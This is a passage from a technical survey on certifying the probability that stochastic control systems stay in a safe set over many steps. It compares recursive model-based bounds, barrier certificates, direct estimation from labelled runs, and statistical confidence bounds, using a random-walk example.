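Jang and colleagues describe how the true safety probability falls over time by treating one step of the recursion as an operation on functions. Let $Z_t(x)$ be the probability that a run from $x$ is still safe after $t$ steps. An operator $\mathcal{A}$ replaces a function with its expected value at the next state, counting unsafe states as zero. Then $Z_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}Z_t$, so applying $\mathcal{A}$ $t$ times to a function that is 1 on safe states and 0 elsewhere gives the safety probability after $t$ steps.

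The operator is linear and, like a matrix, has eigenfunctions, which it only rescales: $\mathcal{A}\phi = \gamma\phi$. After many applications the component with the largest eigenvalue outlasts the others, and

$$Z_t(x) \approx c\,\phi(x)\,\gamma^t.$$

The eigenvalue $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every starting state, while $\phi(x)$ measures how safe each starting state is relative to the others. Jang and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid where each cell contains an arrow. The system follows the arrow with probability 0.6, and otherwise stays put or moves to one of the other neighbours. On a logarithmic scale, the safety curves for three starting cells become parallel lines.

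For the random walk, $\gamma$ is about 0.989 and $c\,\phi(0.25)$ is about 1.19, which gives a safety probability of 0.39 after 100 steps. A walk that has survived for a while fails at each further step with probability 1.1 per cent, so its safety probability halves about every 63 steps. The approximation is poor at first, giving 1.06 at ten steps, because the walk has not yet spread out towards the limits.

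The result needs technical conditions on the operator, including a gap between the largest eigenvalue and the rest. It also assumes that the system can reach any part of the safe set from any other before failing. If the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves, this assumption fails and the safety probability can level off above zero.

Jang and colleagues learn $\gamma$ and $\phi$ from recorded runs and use them to constrain reinforcement learning and to choose among candidate actions for a robotic arm that prepares food. A learned eigenvalue is an estimate, not a proved bound, and small errors in it matter over long horizons. Raising the eigenvalue from 0.989 to 0.990 multiplies the predicted safety probability by about 1.1 after 100 steps and by 2.7 after 1,000.

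### A slightly wrong model

Suppose a model of one step is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system give to any event. Now imagine running the two side by side from the same state. Their next-state distributions overlap by at least $1 - \varepsilon$, so it is possible to draw the two next states together in such a way that they coincide with at least that probability. If they coincide, the same argument applies to the following step. The two runs therefore agree for all $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, and their safety probabilities satisfy

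$$|p_T - \hat p_T| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T \le T\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the first bound is 0.63 and the second is 1.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the compounding version by tracking the overlap between the two state distributions. The usual recursive proof adds $\varepsilon$ at every step as if none of the model's probability were already misplaced, so after enough steps its bound on the misplaced probability exceeds 1.

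The compounding bound can't be improved without more information than $\varepsilon$. Lobel and Parr show this with two processes that start in the same state. One stays there forever, and the other leaves with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and never returns. If that state is the only safe one, the first process stays safe for $T$ steps with probability 1 and the second with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$.

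In most systems, the actual error is smaller than the compounding bound. Suppose the random walk has steps with standard deviation 0.11, but the model uses 0.1. The total variation distance is about 0.046, so the bound allows the ten-step safety probabilities to differ by up to 0.38, but they differ by only about 0.01. The bound counts any difference between the real and modelled runs as a possible failure, although most differences only shift the walk by a few hundredths of a unit in the middle of the safe set.

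Error formulas for grids can be just as pessimistic. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) works through a two-variable example in which the error is

$$N(H_1\Delta_1 + H_2\Delta_2).$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps, $\Delta_i$ is the cell width in variable $i$, and $H_i$ bounds how fast the next-state density changes with that variable. For the random walk, $H$ is about 8, so cells of width 0.02 give an error of 1.6 over ten steps. A refinement that cut this error to a quarter would still leave 0.4. The interval model with the same cells lost only 0.013, because it needs no separate error formula.

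### Estimates that amplify their own errors

Kernel estimates can do worse than linear growth, because some of the weights they give to recorded next states may be negative. Let $e_t$ be the largest error in the estimated failure probability at step $t$. It has two parts. The weighted sum would be off by up to $\varepsilon$ even if it used the true values of $V_{t+1}$. It actually uses estimates of those values, whose errors it multiplies by the weights. If the absolute weights add up to at most $c$, then

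$$e_t \le \varepsilon + c\,e_{t+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_0 \le \varepsilon\,(1 + c + c^2 + \cdots + c^{T-1}).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the error is at most 0.1 if $c = 1$, but the bound rises to 2.6 if $c = 1.05$, which is useless for a probability. In the three-transition example from the previous section, the absolute weights at the edge of the safe set add up to $c = 1.16$, so the accumulated error can reach 21 times the one-step error after ten steps. Clipping estimates to $[0, 1]$ keeps them valid as probabilities, but the error can still grow to cover most of that range.

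Non-negative weights that add up to 1 keep $c$ at 1, which is one reason to average over nearby data instead of using the exact regression formula. But averaging increases $\varepsilon$ wherever it blurs a sharp change.

The jump at the edge of the safe set, which undermined part of Thorpe and Oishi's proof, also affects these bounds. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) point out in *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* that no function in the feature space of a continuous kernel can match the jump closely everywhere, so a uniformly small $\varepsilon$ may not exist at the first backward step. They instead use the kernel estimate only to build a robust Markov model, whose sets of transition probabilities cover both the learning error and the division into cells.

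### Worst cases that repeat

A fixed barrier charges its worst-case rise $\beta$ at every step, which puts a hard limit on how long it can be useful. Follow a run until it fails, and let $\tau$ be the number of steps this takes. The barrier starts at no more than $\eta$, rises by at most $\beta$ per step on average, and is at least 1 at failure. Therefore

$$1 \le \eta + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

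For any fixed barrier with a constant $\beta$, $\eta + \beta T$ is at least 1 when $T$ is at least the average time to failure, so the certificate is vacuous. The random walk from 0.25 takes about 106 steps to fail on average, so no such barrier can certify a positive safety probability over 106 steps, even though the true probability is 0.37.

Bounds from robust Markov models can weaken over a run for a different reason: the models allow a drone of fixed but unknown mass to be heavy in one cell and light in the next. Suppose the drone alternates between climbing and descending. A heavy drone fails on each climb with probability 0.01, a light one fails on each descent with the same probability, and all other steps are safe. Over 100 steps, either drone stays safe with probability $0.99^{50}$, about 0.61. But the model also allows the drone to be heavy on every climb and light on every descent,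 which lowers the certified probability to $0.99^{100}$, about 0.37. Analysing each mass separately and taking the lower result would avoid this loss, but this is only practical when few quantities are unknown.

Methods that estimate a new expectation at every backward step also have to divide their permitted failure probability among $T$ estimates, which widens their confidence intervals only modestly. With an overall confidence of 0.99 and 100 steps, a confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality becomes about 41 per cent wider. A robust Markov model avoids this widening because it can reuse one set of intervals at every step.

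Adding up the one-step errors increases the data requirement far more. To keep the total error fixed, each one-step error has to shrink in proportion to $1/T$. Statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the data needed per estimate grows roughly with $T^2$. By the same inequality, keeping the total below 0.01 over 100 steps takes around 460 million samples for each expectation. Sharper inequalities reduce this number when failures are rare.

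### Repeating a one-step guarantee

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* reaches a $T$-step bound by chaining one-step guarantees. The engineer knows the dynamics $f$ but has only $M$ recorded disturbances. The method looks for a function $h$ that is positive only on safe states and satisfies

$$h(f(x,d)) \ge \gamma\,h(x)$$

for every safe state $x$ and every recorded disturbance $d$, where $\gamma$ is now a chosen constant between 0 and 1. None of the recorded disturbances can then push the system out of the region where $h$ is positive. If $h$ depends linearly on $m$ coefficients, and

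$$M \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\right),$$

then with confidence $1-\delta$ a fresh disturbance keeps the system in that region with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, from every state in the region. Since this covers whatever state the system has reached, the probability of staying in the region for $T$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$.

The required data grows in proportion to the horizon $T$. For a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, which has 15 coefficients, certifying a safety probability of 0.98 with confidence 0.999 takes about 2,200 disturbances for one step and 217,000 for 100 steps.

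The guarantee must hold for all states at once. Another version in the same paper allows more general functions, but its confidence level applies separately to each state chosen in advance. The datasets for which the bound fails may differ from state to state, so a dataset that works for most states could still fail for one the run later visits. The one-step bounds therefore can't simply be multiplied together, and the paper leaves the extension to several steps for future work.

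Chaining also assumes that the system is always at the worst state in the region, which makes the method useless for the random walk. At the upper edge of any region, the walk steps outward with probability one half, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5 and the ten-step bound is at most 0.001. The method suits controllers that reliably pull the system back from the edge.

The guarantee is even weaker if the dynamics are also unknown. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) certifies that the next step is safe with high probability from at least a fraction $1-\alpha_1$ of the states in the safe set. The paper suggests applying this guarantee again at each step, but that does not give a bound for a whole run because the system may spend much of its time in the remaining states. For example, a controller that parks a robot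 at one spot could park it in one of those states.

For some systems, the bound doesn't have to keep falling. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, look for a robust invariant set, which is a part of the safe set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. They assume continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and disturbances that can take any value in a known bounded set. They then prove that a robust invariant set exists exactly when there is a starting state from which the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever.

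Once the system enters this invariant set, no further risk accumulates, so the method only needs to chain one-step guarantees until then. It finds a function that grows by a fixed factor at each step outside the set, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ per step. The function has a known maximum, so its starting value gives a limit $K$ on how many steps it can keep growing before the system enters the set. The probability of staying safe forever is then at least $(1-\varepsilon)^K$.

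In one of their examples, the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the invariant set covers a tenth of its area. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the state (0.45, 0) needs $K = 2$, so its certified probability for all time is $0.97^2$, or 0.9409. The finite-time method gives $0.97^T$, which is below 0.05 at 100 steps. This decline comes entirely from the method. The true probability is above 0.9999 at any horizon, because a disturbance large enough to keep the system out of the invariant set after the first step would be more than four standard deviations from the mean.

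### Barriers that change with time

When the model is known, a separate barrier function for each step can remove much of the loss. Let $B_i$ be the function to use when $i$ steps remain. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, require each $B_i$ to be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on unsafe states, as before. The other two conditions become

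$$\begin{aligned}
B_T(x) &\le \eta && \text{for every starting state } x,\\
\mathbb{E}[B_{i-1}(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] &\le B_i(x) + \beta_i && \text{for every safe state } x \text{ and } i = 1,\ldots,T,
\end{aligned}$$

and the safety probability is at least $1 - (\eta + \beta_1 + \cdots + \beta_T)$. The proof is the same backward induction as for a fixed barrier. If each $B_i$ is the exact probability of failing within $i$ steps, every $\beta_i$ is zero and the bound is exact.

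Mazouz and colleagues compared fixed and time-varying barriers on the Lotka–Volterra model of predator and prey populations. The fixed barriers were polynomials of degree 10, and the time-varying ones were of degree 4.

| Steps | $\eta$, fixed barrier | $\beta T$, fixed barrier | Certified, fixed | Certified, time-varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
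| 20 | 0.021 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

Much of the drop to 0.49 is avoidable even with a fixed barrier. The ten-step barrier has $\beta = 0.0072$, and its conditions don't depend on the horizon, so reusing it for 20 steps would certify $1 - (0.011 + 0.144) = 0.845$. The solver instead returned a barrier with a $\beta$ more than three times as large. Adding $\beta$ at every step therefore explains a loss of about 0.15, and poor optimisation explains the other 0.35 or so. The time-varying barriers also took less computation, about 3 seconds for 20 steps compared with 19 for the fixed barrier.

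The true safety probability here is probably very close to 1, but this depends on whether the paper's noise levels are variances, as the notation usually implies, or standard deviations. If they are variances, at least 22 per cent of 20-step runs fail for a simpler system in the same set of tests, $x_{t+1} = 1.05x_t + w_t$, although the time-varying certificate allows only 10 per cent. The results make sense if they are standard deviations. The paper also certifies a safety probability of 0.99 over 15 steps for an oscillator with starting states up to (5, 5), but its printed equations take that state to about (5.5, −7.5) in one step, outside the stated limits of ±7. Either the description or the certificate must be wrong.

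The random walk allows a cleaner comparison because it has a good time-varying barrier with a simple formula. Let $B_i(x)$ be twice the probability that a walk now at $x$ is outside the limits exactly $i$ steps later, regardless of what happens in between. A walk that is already outside has at least an even chance of being outside later, so $B_i$ is at least 1 outside the limits. Averaging $B_{i-1}$ over the next step gives exactly $B_i$, so every $\beta_i$ is zero. The table compares this barrier with $x^2$ for starting states between −0.25 and 0.25.

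| Steps | True safety probability | Fixed barrier $x^2$ | Time-varying barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.34 |

At 100 steps, the true safety probability has fallen by 0.61, and the time-varying bound has fallen by only 0.05 more. The recursion does not cause this extra drop, since it gives the true value when every expectation is exact. Both Laurenti and Lahijanian and *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) prove that finite models approach the true value as their cells shrink.

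All of this assumes that the engineer knows the model. A learned model requires a margin for error, and letting the barrier change with time doesn't remove it. Suppose the margin is $m$ at every step and the estimate is accurate. The lowest value of $B_i$ plus $\beta_i$ must then be at least $m$ above the lowest value of $B_{i-1}$. Summing over the run gives $\eta + \beta_1 + \cdots + \beta_T \geq mT$. With a margin of 0.001, the sum is at least 0.1 over 100 steps, and better barriers, better optimisation or finer cells can't lower that minimum. As the horizon grows, the engineer has to learn the one-step model more accurately or estimate the safety of whole runs directly, where the statistical error doesn't depend on $T$.

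## Estimating the safety of whole runs directly

An engineer can avoid modelling individual steps by running the closed loop many times from different starting states, recording which runs stay safe, and learning how the probability of a safe run depends on the starting state.

### From runs to labels

The engineer first chooses a distribution of starting states and draws $N$ of them, $x_1, \ldots, x_N$. From each one, the closed loop runs for $T$ steps with fresh noise, either in a simulator or on the real machine. The run from $x_i$ gets the label $y_i = 1$ if the state was in the safe set at every step from 0 to $T$, and $y_i = 0$ otherwise. Two runs from the same start can get different labels, but the expected label is

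$$\mathbb{E}[\,y_i \mid x_i = x\,] = \Pr(y_i = 1 \mid x_i = x) = p_T(x).$$

So estimating the safety probability is the standard statistical problem of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no label given an input. The $T$ steps matter only because they determine the label.

Recording when each run first fails is useful because it also gives the labels for every shorter horizon. A longer horizon or a new controller requires new runs. One-step data are easier to reuse. If the recorded transitions cover many different actions, an engineer can use them to assess a controller designed after the data were collected.

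### Why a yes-or-no answer is not enough

Suppose the random walk starts at a point drawn evenly from $[-0.25, 0.25]$. Over ten steps, about 99.5 per cent of runs stay safe, so a classifier that answers "safe" for every start is right that often. Over 50 steps, the true safety probability lies between 0.68 and 0.73 depending on the start, so "safe" is still the most accurate answer for every start. Over 100 steps, the probability lies between 0.39 and 0.42, so the most accurate answer is "unsafe" for every start. More data would not change any of these answers. A yes-or-no classifier shows only whether the safety probability is above or below one half, which is little use for deciding whether it is above 0.98.

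In a deterministic system, the starting state determines the whole run, so a yes-or-no classifier could in principle predict safety perfectly. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) uses such classifiers for deterministic systems. For random systems, it estimates features of the distribution of outcomes from each state.

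Getting probabilities out of a classifier mostly depends on the loss used to train it. If the classifier outputs a number $q$ for the start $x$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - q)^2 \mid x] = p_T(x)\,(1 - p_T(x)) + (q - p_T(x))^2.$$

The first term comes from chance, so no classifier can reduce it. The second is smallest when $q = p_T(x)$. The expected logarithmic loss, the usual choice for neural network classifiers, is smallest at the same $q$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, ordinary training therefore moves the classifier's output towards the safety probability.

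A trained network can still be overconfident, so people check its calibration. Among starts with an output near 0.9, about 90 per cent of runs should be safe. But a calibrated network can still be wrong about a particular start. A classifier that outputs 0.995 for every start of the ten-step walk is perfectly calibrated, although the true probability of a safe run from 0.25 is only 0.988.

### One weighted sum instead of many

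The kernel version uses the same weights $w_i(x)$ as a conditional mean embedding, and applies them once, to the labels:

$$\hat p_T(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x)\, y_i.$$

The recursion applies its weights $T$ times. Let $s$ be a list with an entry for each recorded next state $x_j^+$, equal to 1 if that state is safe and 0 if it is not. Let $W$ be the table whose row $j$ contains the weights $w_i(x_j^+)$, or zeros if $x_j^+$ is unsafe. The recursive estimate from a safe start $x$ is then

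$$w(x)^{\top}\, W^{\,T-1} s.$$

For a horizon of 100 steps, the recursive calculation multiplies by $W$ 99 times, and any error in the weights enters each time. The error enters the direct estimate only once, so its error bound has no counterpart to the sum $1 + c + \cdots + c^{T-1}$ that made the recursive bound grow.

As a small example, suppose someone runs the walk for ten steps from each of the three starting points used earlier, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The weights for a start at 0.25 are −0.083, 0.575 and 0.496. If all three runs stay safe, which happens about 85 per cent of the time, the estimate is the sum of the weights, 0.988, which matches the true value by luck. If the run from 0.5 fails, the estimate drops to 0.492. Three labels are far too few, but the calculation is the same for three thousand.

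The estimate still approaches zero far from the data, but this is cautious because a low value here means danger. Labelling failures with 1 would remove this advantage. Even so, the estimate can still be too high. With three safe runs, it is 0.494 at the edge of the safe set, where the true ten-step safety probability is about 0.18.

The function to be learned is also easier in direct estimation than in the recursion, which has to reproduce the jump at the edge of the safe set at every backward step. A direct estimator works only with starting states, which are usually well inside the safe set. The jump still affects how many runs fail, but the estimator doesn't have to reproduce it.

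### How the horizon still matters

A label is either 0 or 1, so its variance is $p_T(x)(1 - p_T(x))$. This is at most 1/4, when the safety probability is one half, and that limit holds for runs of any length. The table shows the variance for walks from 0.25 and the number of runs from that point needed for a standard error of 0.01.

| Steps | Safety probability | Variance of one label | Runs needed |
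|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 115 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 700 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 2,200 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 2,400 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1,100 |

For this standard error, 2,500 runs per starting point are enough, whatever the system or horizon. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 23,000 runs from one start are enough to ensure with confidence 0.99 that the estimate overstates the safety probability by at most 0.01, again whatever the horizon. Adding up one-step errors over 100 steps took around 460 million samples for each expectation, although that figure assumes the errors accumulate in the worst possible way.

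The kernel version shares data between starts, and its noise has a similar limit. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of $\hat p_T(x)$ due to random labels is at most half the length of the weight vector, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(x)^2}$. That length depends on where the starts are and on the kernel settings, but not on $T$.

The limit covers only noise. An estimator that uses labels from nearby starts also makes an error if the safety probability changes quickly between them, and a long horizon can make it change more quickly. Suppose each step multiplies a system's distance from zero by 2 and by a random factor whose logarithm has standard deviation 0.1, and the system is unsafe beyond a distance of 1. Over one step, the safety probability falls from 98 to 2 per cent as the starting distance rises from 0.41 to 0.61. Over ten steps, the same fall happens between 0.0005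 and 0.0018. If the starts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about one run in 760 begins in that range, and a kernel with a length of 0.1 would average over the whole transition.

The random walk doesn't have this problem, because each step adds Gaussian noise to the state. Two safe starts a small distance $d$ apart have next-state distributions that differ by at most about $4d$ in total variation, so their safety probabilities also differ by at most about $4d$ at any horizon. The noise also keeps $p_T$ simple by the standards of the kernel method. A Fourier calculation shows that some function in the feature space of a Gaussian kernel with $\ell = 0.14$ equals $p_T$ on the safe set and has a norm below 2.4, however large $T$ is. Neither property is guaranteed for a general closed loop, because in many machines the noise affects only some of the state variables, and kinks in a neural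 controller can produce kinks in the safety probability.

The other drawback is having to carry out the runs. A drone that updates its controls 50 times a second takes 30,000 steps in a ten-minute flight, and 2,500 such flights would take over 400 hours. Some would end in crashes, which are part of the data. This is tolerable in a simulator, but the estimate then applies to simulated flights rather than real ones.

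### Forerunners

Computer scientists were learning safety-like probabilities from labelled runs well before the recent work on certificates. Statistical model checking simulates a random model many times and counts how often a run satisfies a stated property, but it handles only one setting of the model's parameters at a time. In *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains*, Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti (2014) wanted the probability for every value of an uncertain parameter, such as the infection rate in an epidemic model. They proved that under mild conditions the probability is a smooth function of the parameter, so a run at one value also gives information about nearby values.

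Their method reduces each run to a true-or-false label and models the satisfaction probability as $\Phi(g(\theta))$, where $\theta$ is the parameter and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which turns any real number into a probability. The function $g$ has a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over smooth functions. The method uses the labels to update this prior by Bayes' theorem, with an approximation because the exact calculation is intractable. This gives an estimate with an uncertainty band at every parameter value, including values that were not simulated.

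One test estimated the probability of fewer than four random arrivals in a unit of time, for 46 arrival rates between 0.5 and 5. A single run at each rate recovered the rough shape of the curve, and five runs at each rate improved the estimate considerably. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict how many runs a given accuracy requires, and recommend watching the uncertainty band as data come in. *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (2021) describes the method as Gaussian process classification and interprets the classifier's output as the probability that a run satisfies the property.

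Smoothed model checking becomes a direct safety estimator if the starting state replaces the parameter. The smoothness theorem doesn't automatically carry over, because it covers changes in the rates of a model whose states are typically whole-number counts, and a starting state enters the dynamics differently.

Neural predictive monitoring uses the system's state as input to warn of trouble ahead while the system is running, when there is no time for full verification. An engineer labels many states offline and trains a neural network to predict the labels quickly. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) extended this to random systems. Its method predicts an interval for how robustly a run will meet its requirement, which distinguishes runs that barely stay safe from those that stay well clear of danger.

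For the random walk, a natural measure of robustness is the smallest distance to a limit during the run, counted as negative if the walk goes outside the limits. In 95 per cent of ten-step runs starting from 0.25, this margin is above roughly 0.2. If the margin is positive in at least 98 per cent of runs from a state, the safety probability there is at least 0.98. The margin is more informative than a safe or unsafe label because it also measures how close a safe run came to failing. Cairoli and colleagues simulate several runs from each sampled state and train a network to predict a chosen quantile of the margin.

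Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to flight testing in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*. Test pilots fly aircraft whose parameters are not fully known, so they need a clear rule for abandoning a manoeuvre. The method fits a calibrated model of short-term risk to random flights simulated in advance.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) comes closest to the kernel formula above. It applies the same regression weights to estimated safety probabilities, but its input is a pair consisting of a control setting and a time, and each value it fits is already an estimate from many runs of that setting rather than a single label. Its safety level is the lowest probability, over all moments in the run, of being in the safe region at that moment. This can be much higher than the probability of staying safe throughout.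 For the random walk from 0.25, the lowest chance of being inside the limits at any one of the 100 steps is 0.67, at step 100, while the chance of being inside at all 100 steps is 0.39.

Their algorithm also chooses which settings to try next, and allows only those whose safety level is high enough according to a lower confidence bound. This restriction made its predictions much worse in a simulation of a vehicle moving in a plane with turbulence. The mean squared error of the predicted safety levels was 0.0023 when the algorithm could try any setting, but 0.70 when it had to keep the level at 0.9 or above. For a quantity between 0 and 1, an error that large means that most predictions were nearly as wrong as possible. This is probably because the estimates fall to zero for settings far from any the algorithm tried, although most of those settings were safe. The result doesn't contradict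 the accuracy theorem, which covers only the settings that the algorithm has accepted as safe, but it shows that data collected under such a restriction may be of little use for predicting the safety of other settings.

### Barriers and cells as classifiers

In *Safety Certification is Classification* (May 2026), Romao, Schön and Soudjani claim that the direct approach contains barrier certificates and robust Markov models as special cases. All three had helped develop the step-by-step kernel methods described earlier.

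The definitions suggest one way to understand this claim, though this is a reconstruction and their argument may differ. Every method so far produces a function $q$ of the starting state that should lie below $p_T$ and as close to it as possible. A barrier gives $q(x) = 1 - B(x) - \beta T$, so the barrier $x^2$ gives $0.9 - x^2$ for ten steps of the walk. A robust Markov model gives a function that is constant on each cell. Both functions assign each starting state a probability of a safe run, so they are classifiers, and an engineer could test them on labelled runs like any other classifier.

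The methods choose $q$ differently. A barrier or robust model must satisfy one-step inequalities at every safe state, while a trained classifier only has to fit the labels. For the cell between 0.2 and 0.3, the robust Markov model with cells of width 0.1 certifies a safety probability of at least 0.756 over ten steps. A classifier with one value per cell, fitted to many runs, would output the share of safe runs in that cell, about 0.988. This is much closer to the true probability, but it is an average over the cell. The true probability from 0.3 is about 0.982, so 0.988 is not a sound lower bound for every start in the cell.

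On this reading, barriers and robust models are special cases only in the form of their answer. Their soundness proofs rely on knowledge of the one-step dynamics, which the labels do not provide. A direct estimator must therefore get its guarantee from statistics or from assumptions about how smooth $p_T$ is.

### What recursion learns from shared states

Leaving out the intermediate states also throws away information. Suppose a robot can start at A or B and always passes through the same doorway. It cannot fail before the doorway and has a 10 per cent chance of failing after it. An engineer has data from 10 runs starting at A and 990 starting at B.

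The direct estimate for A uses only the 10 runs from A. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 10}$, or about 0.095, which is nearly as large as the risk itself. There is a 35 per cent chance that all 10 runs are safe, in which case the estimated risk is zero. A recursive estimate uses all 1,000 runs to estimate the risk from the doorway, then applies it to A. Its standard error is about 0.0095. The direct method would need 1,000 runs from A to do as well. A kernel could share labels between A and B if they were close together, but here they may be at opposite ends of the building.

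In reinforcement learning, this is the choice between Monte Carlo estimation and temporal-difference learning. Monte Carlo estimation averages the final outcomes from each state. Temporal-difference learning makes the estimate at each state agree with the estimates at the states that follow it. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, calculate how much temporal-difference learning reduces the error in a Markov process with finitely many states. As the data grow, the ratio of its mean squared error to the Monte Carlo error approaches a number they call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient.

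The coefficient for a start is a weighted average, over later states, of the share of visits to each state that come from runs that passed through that start first. States get more weight when runs from the start visit them often and the next step from them is very uncertain. For A, only the doorway has any weight, and 10 of the 1,000 runs that reach it come from A, so the coefficient is 0.01, which matches the tenfold difference in standard error.

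How much temporal-difference learning improves on Monte Carlo estimation depends on how soon runs from different starts meet. In a simulated process with five possible states at each step and a horizon of 120, temporal-difference learning had about a fifth of the Monte Carlo error. Its error in the difference in value between two starts was up to 100 times smaller than Monte Carlo's, because both starts' estimates used the same values after the paths met, so errors in those values cancelled. If runs from different starts never meet, the two methods give identical estimates.

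These results are consistent with the way recursive errors grow over long horizons, because the bounds in the previous section assume that the errors at every step shift the estimate in the same direction. A certificate has to allow for that case. Random errors from limited data tend to cancel in part, so a recursive estimate can be much more accurate than its guarantee. Errors from a wrong model do not cancel in the same way. In a continuous state space, two runs almost never visit exactly the same state, so pooling means treating nearby states as equal, which adds another error at each step.

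Pooling also relies on the Markov property. Suppose the journey from A drains the robot's battery, so runs from A have a 30 per cent risk after the doorway, while runs from B still have a 10 per cent risk. If the recorded state is only the robot's position, the recursive estimate for A settles near 10.2 per cent, which is far too low despite its small standard error. The direct estimate is noisy but centred on 30 per cent. Adding the battery level to the state would correct the recursive estimate, but runs from A and B would no longer share a state at the doorway, so the benefit of pooling would disappear. Cheikhi and Russo describe this trade-off with a website that sends visitors from 100 different pages to a single checkout, and leave open how to choose a state description that balances the two concerns.

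Recursion has the greatest advantage over direct estimation when failures are very rare. Suppose a system must pass through six stages to fail, and at each stage it moves one step closer to failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise recovers for good. The failure probability is then one in a million. An engineer who records 1,000 transitions from each stage can multiply the six estimated probabilities and get a result with a relative standard error of about 23 per cent. Direct estimation would need about 18.5 million runs to reach the same relative error.

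Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove a general result of this kind for finite Markov chains. They study chains in which the relative error of Monte Carlo estimation grows exponentially with the number of states. If moves between neighbouring states stay reasonably likely, the relative variance of the recursive estimate grows no faster than the cube of the number of states. The result applies to estimates from large samples and doesn't provide a sound lower bound. It also requires enough transitions from every state that matters, including states just short of failure, where collecting data on a real machine is most dangerous.

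## Turning the estimate into a guarantee

A classifier output of 0.988 for the start 0.25 is not a certificate, because it could be well above the true safety probability. The simplest remedy is to run the finished closed loop again and collect held-out runs, which are runs that played no part in training the controller or fitting the estimate. The share of these runs that stay safe gives a lower bound on the safety probability with a stated confidence, for any controller and any horizon length.

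### From a count to a lower bound

Suppose an engineer runs the walk $N$ times from 0.25 and labels run $i$ with $y_i = 1$ if it is safe and $y_i = 0$ if it fails. The labels are independent and have mean $p$, the true safety probability. Their average $\hat p$ may exceed $p$ by chance, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it does so by at least a given margin.

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative random quantity with mean $m$ reaches $c$ with probability at most $m/c$. For any $s > 0$, applying it to an exponential gives

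$$\Pr(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) = \Pr\!\left(e^{s\sum_i (y_i - p)} \ge e^{sN\varepsilon}\right) \le e^{-sN\varepsilon}\left(\mathbb{E}\,[e^{s(y-p)}]\right)^N.$$

For a label between 0 and 1, the expectation on the right is at most $e^{s^2/8}$. The whole right-hand side is then at most $e^{-sN\varepsilon + Ns^2/8}$, which is smallest at $s = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with confidence $1 - \delta$,

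$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

If 988 of 1,000 runs are safe and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula subtracts 0.048 from 0.988 and certifies a safety probability of at least 0.940. The deduction is large because the limit $e^{s^2/8}$ allows for labels as variable as fair coin flips, which have a variance of 1/4, while the labels of this walk have a variance of about 0.012.

The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution instead. If each run fails with probability $q$, the chance of seeing at most $k$ failures falls as $q$ rises. The upper bound on the failure probability is the $q$ at which that chance has dropped to $\delta$:

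$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j} q^j (1-q)^{N-j} = \delta.$$

For 12 failures in 1,000 runs, $q$ is 0.023, so the certified safety probability is 0.977. The table shows both bounds at 99 per cent confidence for batches with a typical number of failures.

| Runs from 0.25 | Failures | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.838 | 0.935 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.940 | 0.977 |
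| 10,000 | 116 | 0.973 | 0.986 |

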